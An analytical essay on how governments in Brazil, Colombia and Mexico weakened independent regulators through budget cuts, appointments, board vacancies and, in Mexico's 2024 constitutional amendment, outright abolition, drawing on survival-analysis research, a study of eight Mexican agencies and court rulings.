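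So far the agencies have not won that protection. According to NeoFeed, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva vetoed a clause in the 2026 budget guidelines that would have stopped the government from blocking their funds, and the 11 agencies began a joint campaign to overturn the veto. Brasil Energia (2026) reported a restriction of R$34.3 million at the electricity regulator, Aneel. The agency warned that it might have to cut back its own inspections and those it carries out with 16 state regulators. The Brazilian Report noted that the federal audit court has opened an inquiry into whether repeated cuts are undermining the agencies' mandates.

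The cuts may reflect a shortage of money rather than hostility to regulators. They continued under presidents of both left and right, which fits austerity better than a campaign by one president. The non-payroll budgets of the three unrelated agencies in the table also shrank by similar amounts, as they would under a general squeeze. But all three come from the group whose budgets fell much faster than their staff. Losses elsewhere were far smaller, and total spending at the waterways regulator fell by only 7 per cent. A proper test would compare the agencies with ministries that have similar payrolls, since cuts across the whole government would be poor evidence of an attack on regulators.

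A budget cut prevents the same inspections whether the motive is austerity or a wish to weaken the regulator, but the motive helps predict whether the money will come back. An austerity cut may end when revenue recovers, whereas a president who wants a weak regulator has no reason to restore its budget.

Budget data also don't measure control through appointments. *The Unexpected Actor?* (2026) examines how authoritarian populists in Brazil gained influence over regulatory agencies by appointing military officers to civilian posts. An agency's budget could rise in the same year that officers were appointed to its board.

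### How long Colombian public bodies last

None of these measures covers abolition. *Exploring Agency Termination in Colombia* (Mejía Guinand and Pinzón Caputo, 2022) provides the best regional evidence on that, with a study of 415 public organisations between 1958 and 2020. It uses survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment.

Survival analysis estimates how long organisations last when many are still operating at the end of the study. Suppose a government founds ten agencies. Two close in year three, and three more are only five years old when the data end. One of the remaining five closes in year eight. Counting every agency that has not closed gives a survival rate of 70 per cent, which is too high because three of them have not yet faced years six to eight. Excluding those three gives 57 per cent, which is too low because it ignores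 the five years they did survive.

Survival analysis includes data on each agency for as long as researchers can observe it. If eight out of ten agencies survive past year three, and four out of the five still under observation survive past year eight, the estimated chance of surviving past year eight is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Repeating this calculation at every closure gives a survival curve. Cox regression estimates how much each circumstance multiplies the risk that an existing agency will close. A ratio of 2 means double the risk, and 0.5 means half.

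Mejía Guinand and Pinzón Caputo included nine factors in their regression, of which five were statistically significant.

| Factor | Ratio | Effect on the risk of closure |
|---|---|---|
| Change of president | 4.83 | Nearly five times as high |
| Organisation created in the first year of a presidential term | 2.17 | About twice as high |
| Each further year of the presidential term | 1.81 | 81% higher |
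| Each extra point of GDP in public spending | 0.88 | 12% lower |
| Each extra party in the governing coalition | 0.55 | 45% lower |

They explain the coalition result by the difficulty of bargaining. A president with seven partners has to negotiate with all of them before closing an organisation, and some of them may have friends or voters who depend on it. The survival curves show the same pattern. After 5,000 days, nearly 14 years, an organisation had about a 40 per cent chance of still existing under single-party government and twice that under an eight-party coalition.

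The size of the effect is less certain. If each additional party cuts the risk by 45 per cent, the risk under eight parties is about one seventieth of the risk under one. The survival curves imply something closer to a quarter. The two need not match exactly, because the regression adjusts for other factors and the curves do not, but a gap that wide suggests the fixed reduction per party does not hold at the extremes.

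The effect of the year in a president's term is similarly doubtful. In the regression, closure is about six times as likely in the fourth year as in the first, but the curves show high risk in both years, and the conclusions emphasize the first. A model that multiplies the risk by the same factor each year cannot fit a risk that falls and then rises.

The paper reports 415 observations, one for each organisation, but does not explain which government's coalition it assigned to an organisation that existed under a dozen governments. If it used the coalition in power at the end, it compares closures and survivors from different political eras. Colombia had two main parties until the 1991 constitution opened the system to others, and later coalitions had more members. Closures also became more common, rising from six in the 1980s to more than 35 in the 2010s. That rise could also reflect growth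 in the number of organisations, or laws passed in 1998 and 2002 that developed the president's constitutional power to merge and close them. One coalition figure per organisation makes these explanations hard to separate.

The definition of closure includes mergers, divisions and replacements, as long as the organisation stopped doing at least part of its original job. Colombia's environment ministry, created in 1993, lost its separate status in a merger under President Álvaro Uribe and regained it in 2011. The merger counts as a closure, although the state kept an environment policy throughout.

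The study also covers much more than regulators. Its 415 organisations fall into eleven types, including ministries, research institutes and companies with mixed ownership. Superintendencies, which supervise sectors such as banking, are one of the eleven. The regression does not include legal insulation. The paper leaves that to future research but predicts that insulated organisations survive longer, as Lewis found in the United States.

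### Why Mexico does not contradict the Colombian result

Mexico's abolition of seven bodies in 2024, including two with the strongest legal protection in the country, is consistent with the Colombian finding that small coalitions go with a higher risk of closure. The Colombian measure of coalition size counts parties, from one to eight, whatever their share of seats. Mexico's governing coalition was very large in seats but had only three parties (Morena, the Labour Party and the Greens), with Morena far bigger than the other two, so it counts as small on the Colombian scale.

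In a hypothetical chamber of 100 seats, an ordinary law needs 51 votes. If a coalition has one party with 58 seats and two partners with five and four, the main party can close an agency even if both partners object. A coalition of eight parties with eight seats each looks about as strong, with 64 seats to the first coalition's 67, but any two of its parties can stop the closure by voting against it.

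Mejía Guinand and Pinzón Caputo conclude that presidents with a larger legislative contingent face fewer difficulties, and that the risk to public organisations therefore rises. This claim reconciles Colombia with Mexico, but it is an inference, because they collected data on presidents' seats in both chambers but did not include seats among the nine factors in their regression. Lewis's work on American agencies provides better support, since the risk there rose when one party held both the presidency and Congress.

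The bargaining argument does not fully apply to constitutional amendments. If an amendment takes 67 votes, the first imaginary coalition has exactly enough, so the partner with four seats can block it. On paper, small allies gain power as the threshold rises. Whether they use that power depends on what they want from the larger party. A partner that relies on the larger party for candidacies and budget money may not think a telecoms regulator is worth a dispute. Counts of parties or seats do not measure that dependence.

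Mexico appears to fit the Colombian finding about turnover, since Congress abolished the seven bodies within three months of Claudia Sheinbaum's inauguration as president. But Sheinbaum belongs to the same party as López Obrador, who had proposed the abolition in February 2024. In the Colombian interpretation, a new president closes organisations that do not suit the new programme. In Mexico, the new president carried out her predecessor's plan after the government's number of seats in Congress had changed. A variable that records only a change of president would not distinguish the two cases.

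### What a count leaves out about motive

The Colombian turnover effect may have more to do with procedure than with hostility. Congress has given every Colombian president of the past three decades temporary powers to reorganise the administration, usually for six months and early in the term. Closures would therefore cluster after a change of president even if no new president was hostile to any particular agency.

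Stated reasons don't help much either. When Congress debated Colombia's 2020 budget, the Conservative politician Wadith Manzur proposed closing several entities created under President Juan Manuel Santos, arguing that they were too expensive and that the money could go to social investment. The Conservatives had also opposed the peace agreement that Santos signed with the FARC guerrillas, so the motive may have been cost, opposition to Santos, or both. A dataset would record any resulting closure as a single event under a new president, whatever the motive.

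A count of closures also misses regulators that survive by obeying. A president with enough votes to abolish a regulator may only need to threaten it, and if it then does as it is told, it would appear in the data as a success. The regulators that are abolished may be the ones that resisted, so a survival curve could show independent behaviour shortening an agency's life while legal independence lengthens it.

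The region's figures on tenure and budgets show that practice often differed from the law, and that regulators could lose people and money while their statutes stayed the same. They don't show who wanted this or why. Finding that out requires a close look at events inside particular agencies, such as whether a budget freeze came before or after a ruling that annoyed the president, or how a commissioner who resigned had voted the month before.

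## Eight Mexican regulators under President López Obrador

Regional figures on tenure and budgets rarely show why a regulator lost people or money. Dussauge Laguna and colleagues get closer to the reasons by studying how President Andrés Manuel López Obrador treated eight Mexican regulators. López Obrador, who held office from December 2018 to September 2024, wanted the state oil company Pemex and the state electricity company CFE to lead the energy sector. He called the regulators a neoliberal invention that cost too much and did little for people's welfare. Most of the study's data cover 2018 to 2023, with some from 2024.

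### One president and three legal ranks

The effect of legal status is hard to isolate by comparing countries. If one country's telecoms regulator keeps its independence and another's loses it, the reason could be the statute, the president, the courts, the party system or the economy. The eight Mexican agencies faced the same president, Congress, Supreme Court and austerity programme in the same years, so none of these can explain why López Obrador treated them differently.

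The eight regulators differed in legal status. COFECE (competition) and IFT (telecoms) were constitutional autonomous bodies, while CRE (energy) and CNH (oil and gas) had ministry-level rank within the executive. The president had formal control over the other four: ASEA (energy safety), CNBV (banking), COFEPRIS (medicines) and CONAMER (the quality of regulation).

The design does not fully separate the effect of legal status from that of sector. CRE and CNH, the two agencies in the middle rank, both regulated energy, the president's priority, so their harsh treatment could reflect either their legal status or their sector. ASEA helps a little to separate the two, because it worked on energy from inside a ministry.

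The researchers gathered different evidence for each method of pressure. They used CVs and LinkedIn profiles, public accounts, staff data, press coverage, a searchable archive of the president's morning press conferences, and interviews with regulators and academics between 2017 and 2022. The table shows their main counts. Budget changes are adjusted for inflation, and both budget and staff changes run from 2018 to 2023.

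| Regulator | Appointees with a political background | Early resignations | Budget | Staff | Negative mentions by the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COFECE | 0 of 5 | 1 | −17% | +7% | 48 of 53 |
| IFT | 0 of 1 | 0 | −24% | +9% | 38 of 49 |
| CRE | 0 of 7 | 5 | −71% | −20% | 19 of 34 |
| CNH | 4 of 6 | 4 | −43% | −26% | 3 of 5 |
| ASEA | 1 of 2 | 1 | −50% | +50% | 0 of 1 |
| CNBV | 0 of 3 | 1 | −31% | −1% | 2 of 22 |
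| COFEPRIS | 3 of 7 | 1 | −9% | +3% | 11 of 70 |
| CONAMER | 1 of 2 | 1 | −39% | −14% | 0 of 1 |
| All eight | 9 of 33 | 14 | −33% | +1% | 121 of 235 |

### Appointments and resignations

Nine of López Obrador's 33 appointees to top jobs (27 per cent) had held elected office or a post in the president's party, compared with 2 of 36 (6 per cent) under his predecessor, Enrique Peña Nieto. None of the nine went to COFECE or IFT, where candidates first had to pass the selection committee's exam.

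The measure counts none of the seven CRE appointees as political, but it probably understates the president's influence there, because a candidate can be loyal to a president without ever having held a party post. Journalists and energy specialists pointed to obvious ties between the president and his candidates, and 19 of the 51 press mentions of the candidates were negative. At the Senate hearings the candidates struggled with fairly simple questions about energy regulation, and the senators rejected all of them. The law then required a new list, and López Obrador sent back almost the same names in a different order. Four people from his original list ended up on the board.

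López Obrador proposed a former political adviser twice for the CRE, once for the CNH and twice for the Pemex board, and the Senate rejected the nomination each time. He then made the adviser head of ASEA, a post he could fill without Senate confirmation, although the adviser had no experience of regulation or energy policy.

López Obrador first needed vacancies at the CRE and CNH. Before he took office, his future energy secretary privately asked the commissioners of both bodies to resign. The CNH's head and one colleague left on 30 November 2018, the last day of the outgoing government, and a third CNH commissioner left the following February. Four of the CRE's five commissioners also resigned.

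The CRE's chair stayed, and in February 2019 publicly criticised the president's candidates for the vacant seats. López Obrador responded at his press conference by accusing the chair of a conflict of interest. He kept up the accusations for about a week, including claims about a relative's business in the energy sector, and the chair later resigned. By the end of 2019, the whole board López Obrador had inherited was gone. The commissioners' protection against removal did not help them because he never formally removed anyone.

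Some of López Obrador's own appointees also resigned. His first head of ASEA, an environmental lawyer, was reluctant to approve the Dos Bocas refinery, a presidential priority likely to cause considerable environmental damage. Under heavy political pressure, the lawyer granted the permits in August 2019 and resigned immediately afterwards. CONAMER's head resigned in May 2020, after the Energy Ministry asked to exempt new rules on private electricity generators from the impact assessment and public consultation. The interim successor approved the exemption. In both cases the head resisted only by resigning, and the president got the decision he wanted within months.

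The paper's table lists 14 early resignations, but its text says that 10 "of the 18" had left a fixed term unfinished. The 18 looks like a slip for 14, because 10 of the resignations in the table were at COFECE, CNH and CRE, whose commissioners served fixed terms. The other four were the heads of four agencies under the president's control.

The paper attributes all 14 to government attempts to influence the agencies, which is doubtful for at least one. COFECE's chair, Alejandra Palacios, left in September 2021, on the day her term as chair ended and less than six months before her term as commissioner did. Her departure could easily have been an ordinary career decision, though it did a lot of damage to COFECE's board.

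### Budgets, pay and careers

The eight agencies' combined budget fell from 12.5 billion pesos in 2018 to 8.4 billion in 2023. Some of this was austerity, since López Obrador cut spending across much of the government. But constitutional bodies were supposed to be exempt from automatic cuts, and the Energy Ministry's budget rose significantly while the energy regulators lost money. This comparison with a ministry, which the Brazilian figures lack, suggests that the cuts were politically motivated, at least in energy.

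Budget cuts seem to have depended much more on a regulator's sector than on its legal rank. The combined budget of the three agencies that worked on energy (CRE, CNH and ASEA) fell by 56 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the two constitutional bodies and 23 per cent for the three remaining agencies. The last two figures are close partly by chance, since cuts in the last group ranged from 9 per cent at COFEPRIS to 39 per cent at CONAMER, but there is no sign that constitutional rank protected a regulator's budget. The president's party needed only its control of the Chamber of Deputies, which approves the budget, to make these cuts.

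Staff numbers did not closely follow budgets. Between 2018 and 2023, staff numbers rose at COFECE and IFT, fell by between a fifth and a quarter at CRE and CNH, and grew by half at ASEA even though its budget halved. The official figures may understate CRE's losses, because the researchers think they omit dozens of experienced specialists on temporary contracts whom CRE laid off.

López Obrador's rules on pay and careers also led staff to leave the regulators. In December 2018 he set his own salary at about US$5,500 a month after tax, and managers at the regulators had to take cuts to bring their pay into line with it. Several agencies had paid more than that because they competed with private companies for specialists. In 2019 the Supreme Court struck down two articles of the pay law because it had no clear criteria for setting the president's salary. By then some staff, including at the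 banking regulator, had resigned in anticipation of the cuts.

Congress passed a new pay law in 2021. COFECE and IFT challenged it, as they had challenged the 2018 rules, and the Court ruled in their favour both times. The other regulators belonged to the federal administration and had to accept the lower pay.

A second rule, from 2019, barred former officials of regulatory agencies from working in their field for ten years, up from one. The government said it wanted to stop the "revolving door" between regulators and the companies they regulate. That is a reasonable worry, and the researchers found former regulators who had joined such companies, although only after the legal waiting period. But a ten-year ban gives a telecoms engineer or a competition lawyer a strong reason not to take the job. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2022, a decision López Obrador called "aberrant". Dozens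 of regulators had already left, saying that the rule had illegally damaged their careers.

The agencies won most of these cases, but a favourable ruling two or three years later does not bring back staff who have taken other jobs. A government that wants a regulator to lose its experts may therefore benefit from such a rule even if it expects to lose in court.

### Policies, statutes and press conferences

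López Obrador also reversed the energy regulators' work. On 11 December 2018 he cancelled the auctions through which the CNH awarded oil and gas contracts, including 37 conventional onshore blocks, with a projected investment of US$2.3 billion. After his appointees took over the CRE, it practically stopped granting permits to private companies for new petrol stations and other activities. In 2021 Congress changed the electricity law to give CFE's power priority on the grid over cheaper and cleaner private power.

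COFECE challenged the electricity law through a *controversia constitucional*, a lawsuit in which one public body accuses another of invading its constitutional powers. According to Energía a Debate, the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the law did not affect COFECE's own powers, regardless of its effect on competition in electricity. The vote was six to five.

COFECE did better in court when it could show that another body had taken over its powers. In 2019 it authorised an arrangement between the trading company Trafigura and its partners in a fuel storage project, but the CRE rejected it. Energy Magazine reported that the Court ruled that the CRE could not decide on such mergers without COFECE's opinion. The right to sue therefore helped COFECE protect its own powers, but did not let it stop the government from making a market less competitive by law.

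Changing the agencies' legal status was harder. Just before López Obrador took office, his party, Morena, tried and failed to put the CRE and CNH back under the Energy Ministry, although his appointments soon gave the ministry much of the same control. In 2020 the government placed COFEPRIS under the health undersecretary who was running the response to Covid-19. That June Ricardo Monreal, a Morena senator, proposed a constitutional amendment to merge COFECE, IFT and the CRE into a single institute. López Obrador liked the idea if it saved money, but it did not advance in Congress. The government could quickly demote an agency that was already part of a ministry, but it could not change the status of one established in the constitution until Morena had the votes for an amendment.

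López Obrador could still criticise it, however. He held 1,349 press conferences between December 2018 and 8 May 2024 and mentioned the eight agencies 235 times. Just over half of the mentions were negative, and only 2 per cent were positive. The share of negative mentions rises with legal rank:

- 84 per cent for COFECE and IFT
- 56 per cent for CRE and CNH
- 14 per cent for the four agencies under his formal control

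In February 2022, López Obrador said that the "neoliberal technocrats" had created COFECE to prevent competition and harm Pemex and CFE. Officials who spoke at the same events were critical in 28 per cent of their mentions, and journalists in 14 per cent.

The pattern fits a president who criticises the bodies he can't give orders to, but other factors explain part of it. COFEPRIS authorised vaccines during the pandemic, so many of its 70 mentions were probably routine news. The counts also don't show whether López Obrador's attacks changed anyone's opinion of the agencies.

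### How vacancies disabled COFECE

López Obrador's most effective method against COFECE was inaction. *Controversia Constitucional 207/2021* (2023), the Supreme Court's judgment in the case that followed, gives the dates.

The constitution gave the president no deadline for choosing a nominee from the selection committee's list. We can calculate from the dates in the judgment how long lists went without a nomination once the first board was in place.

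| List reached the president | President | Days until he nominated someone |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Peña Nieto | 330 |
| December 2016 | Peña Nieto | 105 |
| October 2017 | Peña Nieto | 164 |
| December 2018 | López Obrador | 43 |
| February 2020 | López Obrador | 25 |
| November 2020 | López Obrador | At least 741 |

All three of Peña Nieto's nominations in the table were also slow, and López Obrador's first two were faster than any of them. The lack of a deadline was a weakness from the start, but until late 2020 it caused only delays. COFECE's board always had enough members to work, so nobody had much reason to add a deadline.

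COFECE's board lost two commissioners in February 2021, when one died on the 4th and another's term ended on the 28th. The president already had a list of candidates for the second seat and received one for the first on 20 April, but he sent the Senate no nominees. A Senate committee urged him to act in May, and COFECE's chair wrote to his legal office in August. When she left in September, only four of the seven seats were filled.

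Four members could decide ordinary cases by majority, but COFECE's strongest powers needed five votes. Without a fifth commissioner it could not:

- order companies to remove barriers to competition, or sell off assets, after an investigation into a whole market
- regulate access to essential inputs, meaning facilities or goods that competitors cannot do without
- issue regulations or change its own internal statute
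- appoint or dismiss its head of investigations

On 25 November 2021 COFECE's board suspended work on two sets of guidelines because it could not vote on them. Energía a Debate reported that COFECE also suspended an investigation into jet fuel while the president held three lists of candidates.

If López Obrador had filled the two earlier vacancies, the chair's departure would have left six members, and COFECE would have kept all its powers. Instead, that one resignation took the board below the threshold. A supermajority rule inside a regulator stops a narrow majority of commissioners from breaking up a company, but it also lets somebody outside the regulator block such decisions by leaving three seats empty.

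COFECE sued on 3 December 2021. López Obrador's lawyers argued that he could not have failed to act, because no rule set a deadline. They also argued that the constitution barred legal challenges to the selection process, that four commissioners could still decide cases, and that the fifth vote was lost because the chair had resigned.

The Court ruled for COFECE on 28 November 2022. It held that the president had a duty to choose candidates within a short but reasonable time. The immunity rule protected the process from challenges by disappointed candidates but did not cover a refusal to carry it out. The Court distinguished an "inhabilitante" (disabling) omission, which leaves a body unable to use all its powers, from one that leaves it working with fewer members. Both violate the constitution, but the disabling kind needs an urgent remedy. The Court gave the president thirty days to nominate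 candidates, and ten days to send another name if the Senate rejected one.

The ten-day limit came from the 2013 amendment, which gave the president ten days to propose COFECE's first commissioners but set no deadline in its permanent rules. A permanent deadline would have made the president's breach obvious much earlier, though he might still have missed it. The Senate had thirty days to vote on nominees but took 82 days in 2019 and 210 in 2020, during the pandemic.

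López Obrador complained that COFECE defended private companies instead of the people, but he obeyed the court. He sent the first nomination three days after the ruling and two more in January 2023, and the board was complete by March. Vocero reported that the opposition senator Xóchitl Gálvez attributed the first appointment to the lawsuit, and the timing strongly suggests she was right. The seat that was vacant longest had been empty for about two years by then, and COFECE spent almost half of that time waiting for the judgment.

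The Court's order restored COFECE's board, but late. The Court later issued a similar order to the Senate over empty seats at the information commission, INAI (SCJN, *Controversia Constitucional 280/2023*, 2025).

### Why IFT never got its board back

Four IFT terms ended between 2019 and 2022, as the staggered design intended. López Obrador filled the 2019 vacancy but left the other three seats empty, arguing that the candidate lists were invalid. Only two of the selection committee's three members had drawn up the lists. The third member was the head of the education evaluation institute (INEE), which Congress had abolished in 2019 in an education reform that López Obrador had promoted.

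This was a weak argument. The constitution let the committee decide by majority, and two of its three members were a majority. He also made COFECE nominations from lists that the two-member committee drew up after INEE was abolished, both in March 2020 and after the Court's ruling.

According to the academic study, the president stopped the appointment process from 2020. IFT (2022) gives a slightly different history in a press statement about its own lawsuit. It says that he nominated two women on 16 December 2020, the Senate rejected both, and he proposed nobody after that. The constitution required him to keep sending names from the list until the Senate accepted one or only one candidate remained, whom he could appoint directly. If IFT's account is right, the Senate refused first, and the president's failure was not trying again. The nominations also show that he accepted the two-member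 committee's lists for IFT as late as December 2020.

From March 2022 IFT had only four of its seven commissioners, all men, although the constitution required gender parity. The committee had already held three selection rounds for women only. IFT changed its internal rules so that four members could run the board, but they still could not make some decisions.

The four commissioners voted unanimously to sue, and IFT filed its case on 22 August 2022 (the study puts it in September). The Supreme Court accepted the case but still had not decided it when Congress voted to abolish IFT in November 2024. COFECE's case had taken just under a year. At the same pace, IFT would have had a ruling by August 2023, more than a year before the vote. Dussauge Laguna and colleagues expect the Court to close the case without a decision, and they don't explain why it took so much longer than COFECE's. A regulator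 that relies on the courts for protection also depends on how quickly they rule.

INEE's abolition also exposed a flaw in the committee's design. The committee drew its members from three independent institutions so that no president could control the exam, but one of the three had nothing to do with competition or telecoms, and Congress closed it in a dispute over education. The appointment rules did not say who would replace a missing member. Adding institutions to a committee makes it harder to capture but also more likely to end up incomplete.

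### What legal status changed

A regulator's legal status affected how López Obrador put pressure on it and how quickly that worked. He could control agencies formally under him by appointing allies, moving the agencies within the administration or pressuring the people who ran them. At the CRE and CNH he needed resignations and then Senate hearings, but he still had new boards in place early in his term. COFECE lost the powers that required five votes in September 2021, 33 months after he took office, and IFT fell to four members after 39 months.

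Neither constitutional body ever came under the president's control. In March 2023 four of COFECE's seven commissioners were López Obrador's appointees, but none had a political background by the study's measure. This was largely because the exam limited him to three to five qualified candidates for each seat. The exam probably also made vacancies more attractive to him, since a president who cannot appoint a loyalist may prefer to appoint nobody. An empty seat at COFECE harmed the regulator more than an unsympathetic expert would have.

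Veto player theory suggests that a hostile government without the votes to abolish regulators would use vacancies, budget cuts and loyal appointments against them, most heavily against the best-protected ones. Vacancies fit this pattern, as they affected COFECE and IFT most. But the loyal appointments were made at other regulators, and the energy regulators had the deepest budget cuts. Credible commitment theory explains the energy cuts better, since López Obrador favoured Pemex and CFE over private investors.

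Constitutional status also gave COFECE and IFT access to the Supreme Court, where they litigated over pay, appointments and powers. The CRE's chair made a few timid attempts to resist, but after that neither the CRE nor the CNH resisted to a comparable degree. Dussauge Laguna and colleagues conclude that institutional design matters only up to a point, and that populist political choices tend to prevail over it. The first claim is well supported. The second rests partly on events in 2024, since at the end of 2023 COFECE had a full board, a favourable ruling and more staff than in 2018.

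### Limits of the comparison

A study of one president can't separate the effect of populism from that of the president himself. According to the study, earlier Mexican governments also cut regulators' budgets and appointed partisans at times, but never so broadly or systematically. It supports this with figures only for appointments and, to some extent, budgets, and gives no count of early resignations or hostile remarks under Peña Nieto. Peña Nieto is also an unusually friendly baseline, because he created several of the agencies in their modern form.

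The groups are very small, with two regulators in each of the upper ranks and four in the lowest. Sector affects the comparison even outside energy. The authors think some of López Obrador's worst clashes with COFECE and CONAMER arose when they got in the way of his energy plans. IFT may be the best test of constitutional status, since telecoms was not a priority for him. It had no early resignations or political appointees and its staff grew, but its budget fell by a quarter and three of its seats were empty.

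Most of the data also stop in 2023, before the final test of whether higher legal status protected a regulator. In November 2024, Congress approved an amendment that abolished COFECE, IFT, CRE and CNH, the four of the eight with the highest legal status, and left in place the four under the president's formal control.

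## Mexico's abolition of seven bodies in 2024 and what replaced them

López Obrador wanted to reorganise the regulators long before he had the votes. Ricardo Monreal's 2020 merger plan failed, and when López Obrador proposed abolition on 5 February 2024, his coalition still lacked a two-thirds majority in Congress. His bill covered seven bodies, including COFECE, IFT, the CRE, the CNH and the information commission INAI. The other two were CONEVAL, which measured poverty and evaluated social programmes, and Mejoredu, which worked on improving schools and had been created by López Obrador's own education reform five years earlier.

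### How the amendment passed

In the general election of 2 June 2024, the coalition of Morena, the Labour Party and the Greens took about 73 per cent of the seats in the Chamber of Deputies with about 55 per cent of the vote. Mexico elects 300 of its 500 deputies in single-member districts, which favours the largest group. Under the constitution, a party's share of seats may not exceed its share of the vote by more than eight points, but the electoral authorities applied this limit to each party separately, which allowed the coalition a gap of about 18 points. If they had applied the limit to the coalition as a whole, it could have held at most 63 per cent of the seats, or 315, which is 19 short of two thirds of the full Chamber.

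The votes below come from the committee report that went to the Senate floor, Senado de la República's *Dictamen de las Comisiones Unidas de Puntos Constitucionales, y de Estudios Legislativos* (2024), and from Convergencia Latina's *With the elimination of the IFT, a new regulatory stage begins* (2024). The state votes come from Jalisco TV.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Needed | Spare votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
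| Chamber of Deputies, whole bill | 347 | 128 | 317 | 30 |
| Chamber of Deputies, late changes to the bill | 332 | 119 | 301 | 31 |
| Senate | 86 | 42 | 86 | 0 |
| State legislatures | 19 | | 17 | 2 |

All 128 senators voted, so the amendment needed every one of the 86 votes it received. The coalition had won only 83 Senate seats in June, so it depended on at least three senators elected for opposition parties. Any one of the 86 could have saved all seven bodies by voting no, and the Greens or the Labour Party could have done the same as a party. The Labour Party did bargain, as the Colombian research on coalitions would predict, but not for the regulators. One of its deputies, Reginaldo Sandoval Flores, obtained a clause under which private companies may never take precedence over the state electricity company.

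The bill had waited in the Chamber for more than nine months, but it moved quickly after a new Congress first met on 1 September and the coalition had the votes. The Chamber approved it on 20 November. The Senate received it on 22 November, its committees approved it unchanged on 27 November, and the full Senate voted on 28 November. Congress declared the amendment adopted on 10 December, once enough states had ratified it. President Claudia Sheinbaum published it on 20 December, and it took effect the next day. Veto-player theory predicts roughly this pattern.

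The courts offered no remedy either. Lawyers already treated the content of a constitutional amendment as beyond legal challenge, and on 31 October 2024 Congress wrote that rule into the constitution.

### Who took over the work

| Abolished body | Who has the function now | Legal status of the successor |
|---|---|---|
| COFECE (competition) | Comisión Nacional Antimonopolio (CNA) | Decentralised agency under the Economy Ministry, with technical and operational independence |
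| IFT (telecoms and broadcasting) | Comisión Reguladora de Telecomunicaciones (CRT) for regulation; the government's digital agency, ATDT, for policy; CNA for competition | CRT: a five-member board inside ATDT |
| CRE (energy) | Energy Ministry, partly through a new Comisión Nacional de Energía | Part of the executive |
| CNH (oil and gas) | Energy Ministry | Ministry |
| INAI (access to information, personal data) | The ministry in charge of internal control, and control offices in other branches | Ministry and internal offices |
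| CONEVAL (poverty and social policy) | INEGI, the national statistics institute | Constitutional autonomous body |
| Mejoredu (schools) | Education Ministry | Ministry |

CONEVAL's work went to INEGI, which is at least as autonomous. This gave INEGI a politically awkward job, since it now measures poverty under the government that appoints its board. The coalition also preserved the autonomy of the central bank, the independent institution that investors watch most closely, so it did not oppose autonomy in every case.

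COFECE and IFT kept operating for almost ten months after the decree that abolished them. Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (2024) provided that they would close only after Congress had passed new competition and telecoms laws, which it did in July 2025. Their successors opened on 17 October 2025, and the remaining commissioners lost their posts that day, regardless of how much of their nine-year terms was left. The Senate did not have to find any of them guilty of grave misconduct, because removal protection covers dismissal from a post, not abolition of the post itself.

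The decree kept a 2013 rule that prevents companies from obtaining a court order to suspend most competition and telecoms decisions while they litigate, although fines and forced sales of assets are not carried out until the court rules. Congress wrote the rule to protect independent regulators from powerful firms, but it now protects agencies that belong to the government, which also runs a telecoms company. *The Price of the Airwaves*, a *Latinvex* article on spectrum fees, criticises the state's dual role as regulator and competitor, citing the subsidised spectrum and public financing of Altán Redes, a wholesale mobile network that now operates under CFE's telecoms arm.

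### Did the trade agreement save the competition authority?

López Obrador's original bill gave COFECE's work to the Economy Ministry and IFT's to the communications ministry. Monreal, by then a deputy, amended it in the Chamber to give responsibility for competition to a separate authority, which would also police dominant telecoms and broadcasting companies. A transitional article in the decree gives that authority its own legal personality and assets and "technical and operational independence" in its decisions, and separates the officials who investigate a case from those who decide it.

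The decree gives the executive control of telecoms regulation, the award and withdrawal of concessions, and concession fees, through whichever department makes telecoms policy. It contains no guarantee of independent regulation. The CRT exists because Congress added it to the telecoms law of July 2025, and an ordinary majority could remove it.

Both concessions are commonly explained by the trade agreement between Mexico, the United States and Canada (USMCA). GZERO Media's *Constitutional changes target regulatory agencies in Mexico* describes the compromise as partly an attempt to avoid contradicting the agreement, which requires Mexico to have independent oversight bodies, ahead of its review in 2026. Wikipedia's *Telecommunications Regulatory Commission* likewise attributes the CRT to concern, which grew while Congress was drafting the law, that putting telecoms regulation directly under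 ATDT would break the agreement.

The choice of sectors supports this. Competition and telecoms, where foreign companies could point to the agreement, received separate bodies, while education and access to information did not. The timing fits too, because both concessions came late, after criticism and as the review approached. In the news report *Mexico amends plan to eliminate telecom regulator IFT*, an analyst named Llerenas thought Monreal's change made a complaint from a trading partner unlikely.

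The official record is less helpful. The February 2024 bill, which sent everything to ministries, already asserted that it respected the USMCA. The Senate committees repeated the assertion in nearly the same words in November, after Monreal's change. Because the same claim accompanied both the weak version and the stronger one, we can't use it to determine which the agreement required. The committees also don't give trade as the reason for the change. They say it was meant to ensure an orderly transition and avoid excessive concentration in particular markets.

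The government may have had other motives. Investors were worried about credit ratings, and in the same news report Rodolfo Ramos of the Brazilian bank Bradesco BBI called the more cautious treatment of the two regulators "a positive sign". TVyVideo, a trade publication, attributes the CRT to criticism of the draft telecoms law more generally. The government would have made much the same concessions to calm markets as to avoid a trade complaint.

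The agreement was probably a main reason the two bodies exist, though the evidence is better for telecoms than for competition. It did not preserve the regulators' autonomy. An office inside the executive can be independent of the companies it supervises without being independent of the government. Where the state owns one of those companies, the office may not be independent of the companies either.

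Even on the strict reading, another government would have to complain for the obligation to be enforced, because the USMCA has no equivalent of the European Commission to take Mexico to court. That government will weigh telecoms against cars, steel and migration. So far the pressure has come mostly from business. Opportimes' *BRT calls for reform of spectrum fee structure in Mexico* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Business Roundtable, a lobby of large American companies, asked for Mexico to re-establish an independent telecoms regulator as part of the 2026 review, so it evidently did not regard the two-month-old CRT as independent.

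### The government's case and the replies

The government's case had four parts, and the Senate committees set most of it out in their report.

López Obrador's bill described the seven bodies as a "golden bureaucracy" that consumed 32.3 billion pesos between 2018 and 2024, which it equated to 5.4 million old-age pension payments of 6,000 pesos, made every two months. For 2024, the committees' figures add up to 5.1 billion pesos, enough to pay the pension to about 141,000 people for a year. That is a substantial sum, and in a country with widespread poverty it is fair to ask whether these bodies should receive it.

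But the comparison treats the whole budget as a saving. The decree transfers the staff and keeps their labour rights, and somebody still has to review mergers and measure poverty. The saving is the difference between the cost of the old bodies and the cost of their successors, which the committees did not estimate. They also wrote that the bodies had received budget increases every year, but their own table shows that the CNH, CRE and CONEVAL each received between 14 and 18 per cent less in 2024 than in 2018, before adjusting for inflation.

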